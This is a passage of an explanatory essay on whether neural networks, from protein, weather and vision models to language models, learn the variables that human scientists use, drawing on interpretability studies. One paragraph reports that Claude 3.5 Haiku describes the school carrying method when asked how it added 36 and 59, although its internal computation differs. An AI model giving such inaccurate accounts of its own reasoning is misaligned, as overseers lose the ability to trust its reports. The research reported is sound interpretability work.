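Some programs predict a protein's shape from its sequence without an alignment, which led people to ask whether they had learned the physics of folding. One of them relies on ESM-2, a language model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in millions of sequences. To find out what ESM-2 had stored, Zhang and colleagues replaced each amino acid in a sequence with each of the 20 kinds in turn and recorded how the model's predictions changed at every position. Applying this procedure to a simple statistical model of coevolution recovers exactly that model's table of which amino acids occur together at which positions.

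ESM-2 gave a similar table. Zhang and colleagues used each table to predict which distant parts of a protein touch, and checked the most confident predictions for 1,431 proteins. ESM-2's were right 80% of the time and the simple model's 67%. The two tables also agreed more closely for larger versions of ESM-2, up to a certain size.

They then hid all of a sequence except two stretches of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded protein, and gradually revealed the neighbours of each stretch. For stretches close together in the chain, ESM-2 recovered half of the contacts once about 16 neighbours were revealed on the outer side of each. Revealing random positions instead was only about a third as effective. In one starch-binding protein, ESM-2 missed the contact with 13 neighbours revealed on each side and recovered it completely with 14. ESM-2 seems to detect a pair of short patterns, or motifs,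 and retrieve how they fit together.

A rough calculation shows that storage on this scale is feasible. Suppose there are 20,000 protein families with an average length of 256 amino acids. Each family has 32,640 pairs of positions, and each pair has 20 × 20 combinations of amino acids, so a full table would hold about 261 billion numbers. If each position touches only about four others, a table of just the touching pairs needs about 4 billion. Motifs shared by several families would reduce this further. ESM-2 improves little beyond about 3 billion parameters.

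ESM-2 therefore does use variables from human science, because biologists were already calculating coevolution tables of this kind. These variables come from evolutionary statistics, not folding physics. The model's accuracy depends heavily on how many relatives of a protein were in its training data, which shouldn't happen if it had learned the physics. Science can describe the same object with more than one set of variables, as Kepler and Newton did with orbits, and the network found the set that suited its training task. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* extracts similar coevolution signals from RNA language models, and also finds that memorisation distorts the usual tests of how well they predict structure.

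### A molecule that stays in a ruined binding site

Predicting how a drug attaches to a protein is a harder test of physics, because it depends on charges and on how the atoms of the two fit together. AlphaFold 3 and its competitors predict the protein and the attached molecule together. On one standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule correctly in about 81% of cases, while the best earlier program was correct in 38%.

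Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four such programs by changing the binding site. One of their examples was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has negatively charged phosphate groups, and positively charged amino acids in CDK2 hold them in place. Masters and colleagues changed all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, and also ran physical simulations to check whether ATP would still bind:

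| Change to the binding site | Simulated probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| All 11 replaced by glycine, the smallest amino acid | 0.42 |
| All 11 replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0.00 |
| Each replaced by an amino acid with very different properties | 0.00 |

All four programs left ATP where it was after the change to glycine. This is only weak evidence against the programs, since the simulations also show ATP binding there fairly often. The other two changes are better tests. With phenylalanine filling the pocket, two programs still placed ATP entirely inside it, and the other two moved it but kept it near. Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. Three of the four programs also kept a drug-like molecule in place in another protein, MEK1, although none had trained on the structure of MEK1 bound to that molecule.

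Masters and colleagues then made the same three changes in 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. For each change, more than half of the molecules that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position.

The programs were somewhat sensitive to chemistry. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule, which stops it from forming the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its pocket. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out of the pocket as methyl groups were added. Another program, Chai-1, moved it out after the first one, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But this was too early according to their own simulations, in which glucose binds with a probability of 0.81 after the first methyl group and 0.06 after the second.

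This is partly because a database search still returns the same related sequences and structures after a few mutations, so most of the network's input is unchanged. The training examples are also of molecules that do bind, so they provide little information about when molecules don't. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that the accuracy of these programs depends strongly on how similar a complex is to their training data. We would expect this from a learner that averages over known complexes using a similarity measure that gives too little weight to the atoms in the binding site.

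### The tree of life in a DNA model

Evo 2 is a language model trained on trillions of letters of DNA from across the tree of life. In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire averaged the model's internal numbers over parts of the genomes of many bacterial species, producing one point per species. The points lay near a curved surface, and species close together along it tended to be close relatives. As with the photographs of the car, distance along the surface was more meaningful than straight-line distance.

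Biologists do use evolutionary distance as a variable, but related species also have similar DNA, and even counts of short DNA sequences reveal some of the relationships between them. By the standard that Li and colleagues set for world models, Evo 2 has learned the evolutionary tree only if its internal numbers reveal the tree better than such counts do. Showing that the model uses the tree to predict DNA would require an intervention.

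*Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* argues that a model can predict which amino acids are likely at each position in a protein without being able to infer the evolutionary relationships among a set of sequences, and that researchers often treat the first ability as if it were the second. Researchers could make the same mistake with DNA, because a map that places close relatives near each other doesn't necessarily record the order in which they diverged.

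### Weather models and storms they have never seen

Weather networks learn from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and they make longer forecasts by using each prediction as the input for the next. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2024) tested whether the Pangu-Weather network had learned how the atmosphere works or only how weather patterns usually continue. They started it from an average state of the atmosphere, which never occurs on a real day, and added artificial disturbances.

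The network responded much as theory predicts. A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the pattern of winds that meteorologists had derived from simplified equations decades earlier. When Hakim and Masanam changed only the pressure pattern in still air, winds developed and came into balance with it over about six hours. Small areas of low pressure in the subtropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if their pressure started more than about 5 hectopascals below that of their surroundings. When they removed all moisture from the air, no hurricane formed.

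These experiments test only the network's outputs, so they don't show how it represents the balance between wind and pressure. They show that its predictions respond correctly to situations unlike its training data, which is stronger evidence that it has learned the right relationships than accurate forecasts of ordinary days would be.

But the artificial disturbances didn't require the network to forecast weather more extreme than any in its training data. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether another network, FourCastNet, could do this. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest. The second version couldn't accurately forecast category 5 storms, although the same laws govern weaker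 ones. Yet it forecast global weather in general about as well as the first, so the usual average scores would not have revealed the problem.

When its training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network still had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, which means it had transferred what it learned from strong storms elsewhere. But it couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. A physical model could do both, because its equations don't depend on which storms anyone has observed.

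### Looking for physics inside a fluid model

In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Walrus, a foundation model that predicts the behaviour of fluids and other continuous materials. This gave them more than 20,000 features, and they used enstrophy, a standard measure of how much swirling motion a fluid contains, to decide which to inspect. They then compared the features across several simulations of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other at different speeds.

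Some features played similar roles in different simulations, but only intermittently, and they didn't correspond neatly to the parts physicists usually divide a flow into. Walrus made systematic errors, such as spreading energy too widely or concentrating it too much. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald linked some of these to changes in which features were active.

Some of the mismatch between Walrus's features and physical variables may come from the method, because of the instability that Barez and colleagues warned about. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same layer of a language model, Llama 3 8B, from different random starting points. Only about 30% of the features were shared. A mismatch between one dictionary and physics therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the physical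 variables, which could be spread over several features or be in another layer. Features that recur across dictionaries would be better evidence, as would changing a feature and checking that the predicted flow changes as physics requires.

### Adding on a clock face

Arithmetic avoids many of these difficulties because we know the right answer to every question and can examine a small network completely. Adding modulo 12 means adding as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. One way to do this is to turn each number into a rotation, with 30 degrees for each hour. 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150, which add up to 420 degrees. That is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

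A network doesn't handle angles directly, but it can store each one as a point on a circle, given by its cosine and sine:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 150° | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The standard formulas for adding angles then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

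sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

This is the point for 2. The network can choose an answer by scoring each candidate by the cosine of the angle between its point and this one. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.87, so a small error could lead to the wrong choice. A second circle, with steps of 150 degrees instead of 30, helps. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

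In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in a small transformer trained to add modulo 113. The network represented numbers with sines and cosines, called Fourier components, at five main frequencies, each corresponding to a circle with a different step size. When the researchers removed the main frequencies, accuracy collapsed, while removing the others did no harm. This is evidence that the network used the main frequencies rather than merely containing them.

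The network had received the numbers only as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in its input indicated that 5 comes after 4. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others, and it came to rely on the circles only after much more training. It therefore needed the right variables only for sums outside its training data. This is one of the clearest cases in favour of Kaufmann's view, although the variables are those a mathematician would use to analyse the problem, not those a child would use when learning to add.

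*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that solve the same problem differently. They also place the numbers on circles, but then take the point halfway between the two inputs. For 9 and 5, this is (−0.43, −0.25), in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling 210 gives 420 degrees, or 60 again. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, the halfway point is in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. The halfway points for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying that line, much like identifying a slice of pizza.

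Unlike the first method, the second gives a weak signal when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint between 0 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 3 and 9, even though the first pair adds up to 6 and the second to 0. Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the methods apart by checking whether a network's confidence depended on the distance between the inputs. They found that small changes in a network's design or starting point could change which method it learned, and that some networks used several methods at once.

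A probe would find each input's position on the circle in both kinds of network. The networks use the same variables for the numbers but combine them differently, so finding a familiar variable in a network isn't enough to tell us how the network will calculate with it or where it will make mistakes.

### Did people supply the variables?

In most of these examples, people who knew the science designed the network and chose its data, so any familiar variable found inside it may be one they put there. King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that people usually choose a predictive model's problem, the form of its inputs and outputs, its training data and its measure of success.

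Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning can never be free of theory, in the broad sense of assumptions and concepts about the subject. As Pereira also argued, a learner can't generalise from data alone. Andrews's main example of assumptions that helped is AlphaFold 2. Its designers gave it sequence alignments because they knew that touching amino acids evolve together. They built it to refine a table of relationships between pairs of amino acids, and trained it with penalties for wrong angles between parts of the protein and for impossible chemical bonds. Even the test of its success relied on structures biologists had determined by experiment.

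Termine, Ratti and Facchini disagree in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, but they use "theory" more narrowly, to mean the knowledge of a particular science. They argue that engineers can build an accurate model without that knowledge. An engineer who has trained an image network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans can retrain it to find arthritis in knee scans, perhaps with a few technical adjustments, without knowing anything about knees. Older programs needed an expert to choose what to measure, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, but newer ones learn what to extract from the images.

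Termine and colleagues accept that AlphaFold's design is full of theory, but say that a model does not need theory in its design to be accurate. They also accept that theory can enter through the data, because scientists decide what to measure and how to label it. They call this "theory-infection" and argue that it plays no role in how engineers build the model.

Both sides can be right, since a learner may need assumptions but none from biology. Whether the engineer knew the theory matters little for Kaufmann's claim, though. If the data already contain the variable because scientists put it there, the network has recovered part of human science, which is weaker evidence about whether nature has the same structure.

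Weather is a good example of infection. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based forecasting model, so their training data approximately follow the known equations even where nobody took measurements. The balance between wind and pressure is real, but the networks learned it partly from a simulation written by meteorologists. ESM-2 is a better case for Kaufmann because it learned from sequences alone, without data on which amino acids touch, and the networks that learned modular addition were given even less help.

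Particle physics has examples on both sides. In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt discuss networks that learned to pick out collisions that had produced a new particle. Physicists usually do this by calculating the invariant mass, which gives the mass of a particle that has already decayed. In suitable units, its square is the total energy squared minus the total momentum squared. If two photons with an energy of 62.5 GeV each fly off in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and the invariant mass is 125 GeV, the mass of the Higgs boson. If they fly off at right angles, the total momentum and the invariant mass are both 88.4 GeV, so the invariant mass can't be calculated from the energies alone.

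In a 2014 study by Pierre Baldi and colleagues, some networks given only basic measurements, such as momenta and angles, did no better when also given quantities like the invariant mass. In 2018, Spencer Chang and colleagues reweighted the particle collisions so that every value of the invariant mass was equally common and the mass no longer helped to identify the new particle. A network that had been very successful then failed badly. Boge and de Regt take this as a vivid sign that the network had learned the mass without being taught it. The result shows that the network depended on information about the mass, but not that any part of the network represents it, because the researchers changed the data and not the network's internal numbers.

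Raban Iten and colleagues built a network that predicted the motion of a pendulum. They forced all the information through a layer with only a few numbers, and these came to match the two constants in the physicist's equation, one for the restoring force and one for friction. They didn't give the network the equation, but by choosing a narrow layer they built in the assumption that a few variables are enough.

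That assumption is not always enough. Physicists have used similar networks to look for unknown particles without specifying what they expect to find. They train a network to compress and reconstruct images of ordinary particle jets (sprays of particles from a collision), then flag any jet it reconstructs badly. This worked well when the ordinary jets came from lighter particles and the unusual ones from top quarks. But when Thorben Finke and colleagues trained a network on top-quark jets in 2021 and used it to look for the others, it did worse than choosing at random.

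Top-quark jets have more complex images, so the network could have succeeded the first time only because complex images are harder to reconstruct. Finke and colleagues tried general remedies, such as blurring the bright pixels, with little success. Another team found that the best way to train the network and measure its errors depended on the kind of unusual jet they wanted to find. Boge and de Regt conclude that physicists have to rely more on theory to make the method reliable. However, a network tuned to find particular kinds of jet may miss particles that nobody expected.

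## Do language models carry the variables that people use?

In the comment that DeLong republished, Kaufmann makes a more specific claim about language models than about machine learning in general. He argues that language models can predict what somebody would have written "in pretty much any context" because training finds the same representations that writers have in their heads. Researchers can't easily observe what is in writers' heads, so they mostly compare the models' representations with variables that political scientists, geographers, linguists and mathematicians use to describe writers or what they write about.

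### A left–right scale for politicians

Political scientists have a well-tested latent variable for one group of writers, members of the US Congress. DW-NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed, gives each member a position based only on recorded votes. It resembles the factor model of test scores, with legislators in place of pupils and votes in place of tests. Each legislator is a point in a space, and each vote is a choice between two points, one for each possible outcome. Legislators tend to vote for the outcome nearer to them. If passing a bill is at 0.5 and rejecting it is at −0.3, a legislator at 0.6 will probably vote yes and one at −0.4 will probably vote no. A program searches for the positions that best explain all the votes.

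The first dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and it predicts votes on a broad range of issues. *L(u)PIN* (2024) points out that a single left–right scale may not suit every democracy and hides differences between issues that American politicians bundle together.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for this variable in three small language models. They wrote prompts requesting a statement by each of 552 politicians, covering the Congress of 2019–21 and the president, and ended each prompt with the words "said that". They recorded the output of every attention head, a unit that carries information from one word to another, and trained a separate linear probe on each head's output to predict the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores. They trained the probes on half the politicians and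 tested them on the other half.

The best single head in each model gave a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores, and combining 32 heads raised this to 0.86–0.89. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15. Nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones.

Most of this could come from knowing each politician's party. Suppose the two parties are the same size and every Republican is to the right of every Democrat, which was close to true in that Congress. A ranking that separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. Giving every member of a party the same score would raise the correlation to 0.87. The probes' results are therefore weak evidence of whether the models can tell a moderate from a radical in the same party.

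Other evidence suggests that language models carry, to some extent, the variables that people use. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) had ChatGPT compare senators in pairs and built a scale from its answers. The scale correlated with DW-NOMINATE, a measure of ideology based on roll-call votes, at 0.97 overall, but at 0.84 among Democrats and 0.65 among Republicans.

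Kim and colleagues were more worried that their models had memorised the scores, which are probably in the training text. So they applied the same probes, without retraining, to 400 news outlets, using prompts that began a report by each outlet. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with slant ratings from politically balanced panels. Congressional scores don't cover news outlets, so the models must represent something more general than a memorised list.

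### Pushing a model to the left or right

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the models use this information. While a model wrote short essays on nine issues, they pushed its internal numbers along the directions the probes had found. GPT-4o, whose ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people, rated the slant of each essay. The strength of the push correlated with the slant at 0.61 in Llama-2 and about 0.4 in the other two models. The effect was in the expected direction on every issue, though weaker on free speech than on immigration or abortion. It also appeared in essays about a 2023 car workers' strike, which began after Llama-2's training data ended. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, report that a similar method works in several languages.

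A newer model gave less tidy results. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's representations of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The best probe direction correctly ranked a random pair of tweets, one from each party, about 94% of the time. Pushing the model along this direction reversed some of its positions. It completed a sentence about "Medicare for All" by praising universal coverage when pushed left and by predicting a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed right. But it argued against repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed, although a left–right scale should predict opposite votes on repeal from legislators at its two ends.

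Tam also deleted the direction, which should have made the text neutral if the model had no other representation of partisanship. A sentence about Bernie Sanders became a bland biography, but one about Medicare for All still leaned right and one about Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may restore what the deletion removed. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues also warn that using a single axis can conflate several political concepts. These models therefore have a left–right direction that affects what they write, but it does not account for all their political behaviour.

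Researchers can also apply the political scientists' method to the models' own answers. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had 42 models vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions and placed the models on the same map as 1,327 legislators. The models' positions covered nearly the whole range between the parties. However, the method assigns a position to any voter, so a model's position is not evidence that it uses such a variable internally.

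### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran an earlier test on geography and history. They put the names of nearly 40,000 places into Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for several kinds of date. The table gives the R² on names that the probes had not seen:

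| Predicted from the name | 7-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Location in the world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of a news headline | 0.56 | 0.75 |

A probe could score well here even if the model had no map and represented only which country each place is in. The probe could learn each country's coordinates and put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, which is 50% for random guesses. In the largest model, leaving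 a country out raised the error from 7% to 16%. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because a hierarchy of regions that ignores national borders could give the same result.

There is also some evidence that the models use dates. In the smallest model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron whose activity followed release dates. They gave the model sentences that named a famous song, film or book and ended "was written in 19". Fixing the neuron's activity at different values changed the decade the model predicted.

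Researchers can recover a rough map from text without a neural network. Gurnee and Tegmark cite work by Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan, who estimated the positions of cities from how often their names occur together. These older maps covered only a few hundred well-known cities and were not very accurate, so the language models contain much more detail. But Louwerse and Nick Benesh also recovered the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. A model that learned that layout would have a variable that Tolkien had in mind, as Kaufmann's claim about writers requires, but the variable would not describe the real world.

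### The structure of a sentence

A model could copy coordinates and voting scores from the internet. Grammar is a more interesting case because writers use it constantly but hardly ever write it down. Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree of links between words. In "The dogs near the gate bark", "bark" comes right after "gate" but links to "dogs". On one standard analysis, "gate" also links to "dogs", so "gate" and "bark" are two links apart.

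*Emergent Linguistic Structure in Artificial Neural Networks Trained by Self-Supervision* (Manning et al., 2020) describes a probe for such trees. The probe is a linear map, fitted so that the squared distance between two words' mapped representations equals the number of links between the words. Squared distances suit trees because each link can be a step of length 1 in its own perpendicular direction, so by Pythagoras's theorem, words two links apart have a squared distance of 2. The probe recovered most of the links that linguists draw from the representations in BERT, a network trained to fill in missing words.

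Like other probing results, this doesn't show that BERT relies on the structure to fill in words. Even so, it fits Kaufmann's claim well, because writers follow the structure without being able to describe it.

In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald (2025) treat language models as working examples of how a system can learn grammar from usage, with categories that are matters of degree. They reject both the view that the models tell us nothing about human language and the view that they make linguistic theory unnecessary. If they are right, a network's grammar may match the linguists' trees only approximately, and so may the grammar in people's heads.

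### Three accounts of 36 + 59

Arithmetic allows a stricter comparison because schools teach a particular method. To add 36 and 59, a pupil adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5 and carries the 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95. The carry is the hidden variable in this method.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other works only on the last digits, and its features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95. The model has in effect memorised the table for adding single digits, as many people have, but it doesn't appear to carry.

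When somebody asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the method taught in school, including carrying the 1, but it doesn't calculate the sum that way. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating them.

The model also uses the last-digit feature outside explicit sums, for example when it predicts the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 (1959 + 36 = 1995). Replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9" changes the prediction to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model uses the sum of the last digits as a variable, because the same feature has the same function in very different text.

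Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more mathematical account, based on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that these models represent each number up to 99 by its size and by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Size and circles together form a kind of helix. To add two numbers, one can add their angles on each circle, as the network trained on modular addition did:

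| Circle repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is close to 95 or 195 |

On the largest circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circle for 10 places them 36 degrees apart, which makes them easier to distinguish. 195 falls at the same point as 95 on both circles, but the number's size rules it out. This is very close to Anthropic's account, in which one path computes the rough size and another computes the last digit.

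To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's internal numbers for it with ones calculated from the helix for the right number. This did 86% as much to restore the right answer as inserting the model's own internal numbers for the right number. Using a polynomial with the same number of terms instead of the helix did 37% as much. The helix described the model's internal numbers less completely on other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. They also couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into a third.

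Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two of the same models, along with two versions of Llama 3, and concluded that the models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules rather than by following a single method. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for nearly all of the models' arithmetic. In the smaller Llama model, 91% of these neurons followed a simple rule. For instance, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when a number is even or when both numbers fall in certain ranges. Each neuron adds a little support to the answers that fit its rule, and the model gives the answer with the most support.

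When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other sums fell less. When they switched off 25 neurons per layer, chosen from the rules that applied to a particular sum, accuracy fell close to zero. Enough rules applied to the sums that the models got wrong, but those rules gave the right answer less support.

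These accounts may describe much of the same mechanism. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a rule, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so it is part of a wave with a period of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted such waves to the most important neurons in GPT-J, and the fitted versions achieved about 75% of the real neurons' performance. The researchers disagree about whether the parts amount to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only a partial view, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the method they describe may be one of several the model uses.

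Language models seem to represent the carry in longer sums. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when models add several numbers, their representations of each answer digit split into separate strands according to the carry coming in from the right. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues, who found that errors in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits. This signal does the same job as the carry pupils learn, but it is a different kind of variable because it can be slightly too large, whereas a pupil either carries the 1 or forgets it.

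### Did the variables come with the text?

When a language model represents left and right, cities, dates or decimal numbers, it may only have inherited them from training text whose writers used them. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes the political regularities in such models as patterns absorbed from the training data.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi develop a broader version of this view in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard language models as a social technology, comparable to markets and bureaucracies, that connects users with the people who wrote the training text. All these systems rely on summaries that keep some features of a complex world and discard the rest, which they call coarse-grainings. A price summarizes how goods are produced, and a language model summarizes an enormous body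 of writing, so we should expect the model to contain many of the writers' categories. Farrell and Shalizi add that some of the model's internal summaries may not correspond to any human concept.

Inheritance doesn't refute Kaufmann's claim about language, which is that the models find what is in the writers' heads. But the political results don't quite fit that claim. A senator writing about taxes isn't thinking about their own left–right score. The left–right direction is an outside description of the senator, like one a political scientist would give. A model that predicts text by many different writers needs such variables to tell them apart, even if none of the writers uses them.

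A single representation in a language model can come partly from people, as arithmetic shows. The small network that learned modular addition also put numbers on circles, although it had never processed any human writing, so circles may simply be a good way for a network to add. But the circles in language models repeat every 10 and 100 numbers, which addition doesn't require. People count in tens, and GPT-J must have learned the importance of ten from how they use numbers, because it stores each number up to 361 as one symbol, without separate digits.

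*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary base-10 addition even for months, days and hours, where it then has to convert the result. To find the month eight months after October, it adds 10 and 8 to get 18, then maps 18 to June. There is no reason to expect a network that had learned the calendar without our numerals to compute 18 first.

To tell whether a model inherited a variable from the people who wrote its training text or discovered it, researchers could look at facts that those people often get wrong. Rome is further north than Philadelphia, but many people believe it is further south. Suppose researchers removed coordinates and maps from the training text. If the model's internal map put Rome too far south, the model would be repeating the writers' mistake. If the map put Rome in the right place, the model would have worked out the location from evidence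 that the writers hadn't put together, such as reports of daylight and travel times.

A harder test would use only text written before a pattern was discovered. By 1860, chemists had recorded many properties of the elements but had noticed only fragments of the pattern that Dmitri Mendeleev published in 1869. If a model trained only on text from before 1860 grouped the elements into Mendeleev's families, and did so better than simple counts of which words occur together, it could not have copied the periodic table. The main difficulty is that much less text survives from that period than language models usually need.

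## What do networks learn when they do not learn our variables?

A network that does not learn our variables may rely on a cue that stops working outside its training data. It may have found a valid description that nobody had thought of. Or it may produce the right outputs from internal parts that don't correspond to anything in particular.

These cases are not equally strong evidence against Kaufmann's explanation. A network that relies on an unreliable cue has missed the good variables, but it fails where his explanation predicts it will. A network that learns a valid new description has still found compact structure, so it contradicts only the shared-variables claim. A network with disordered internals is the hardest case for him, because it succeeds without the compact structure he uses to explain success.

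### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found that networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture, although many researchers had thought they used shape. They tested networks on pictures whose shape and texture pointed to different answers. One was a photograph of a cat given the skin of an elephant by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. A standard network gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Its next guesses were a lemur and a black swan, and it gave almost no probability to any kind of cat. People shown such pictures mostly went by shape.

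The same kind of network learned to use shape when the researchers trained it on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had scrambled the textures, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its usual preference for texture therefore came from its training data.

A network that solves its training task with a cue that isn't part of the real problem is doing what researchers call shortcut learning. Better training on the same data won't fix this. Suppose that half the training photographs show boats and half show cars, that 95% of the boats are on water and 95% of the cars are on roads, that the network reads an object's outline correctly 90% of the time, and that the two cues err independently. For a photograph of a boat on a trailer, the outline gives odds of 9 to 1 for a boat, and the road gives odds of 19 to 1 for a car. Bayes's rule combines these into odds of 19 to 9 for a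 car. Even the best possible predictor for the training data therefore gets this photograph wrong, and testing it on similar data wouldn't expose the problem.

We can't reliably predict how today's large vision models behave from the elephant-skinned cat, because they train on far more varied pictures than ImageNet contains. But convolutional networks, the kind that Geirhos and Michaelis tested, still tend to rely on texture over shape. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) is a recent attempt to make them rely more on shape by changing their design.

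### Learning from images that look mislabelled

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. The change to a picture can be too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations manipulate patterns that do predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as malfunctions.

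To test this, they built a training set that looks wrong to people. They took a photograph of a dog, say, and picked another category, such as "cat". They altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classified the photograph as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". After doing this to the whole collection, they trained a new network on the altered pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels:

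| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal photographs from part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random category | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Gabriel Goh measured a small flaw in the random version. The alterations leave some visible features slightly correlated with the new labels, so a network can learn a little from those features. The fixed version doesn't have this problem. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learned from visible features would label normal dogs as cats and do worse than guessing, so the 43.7% must come from the faint alterations.

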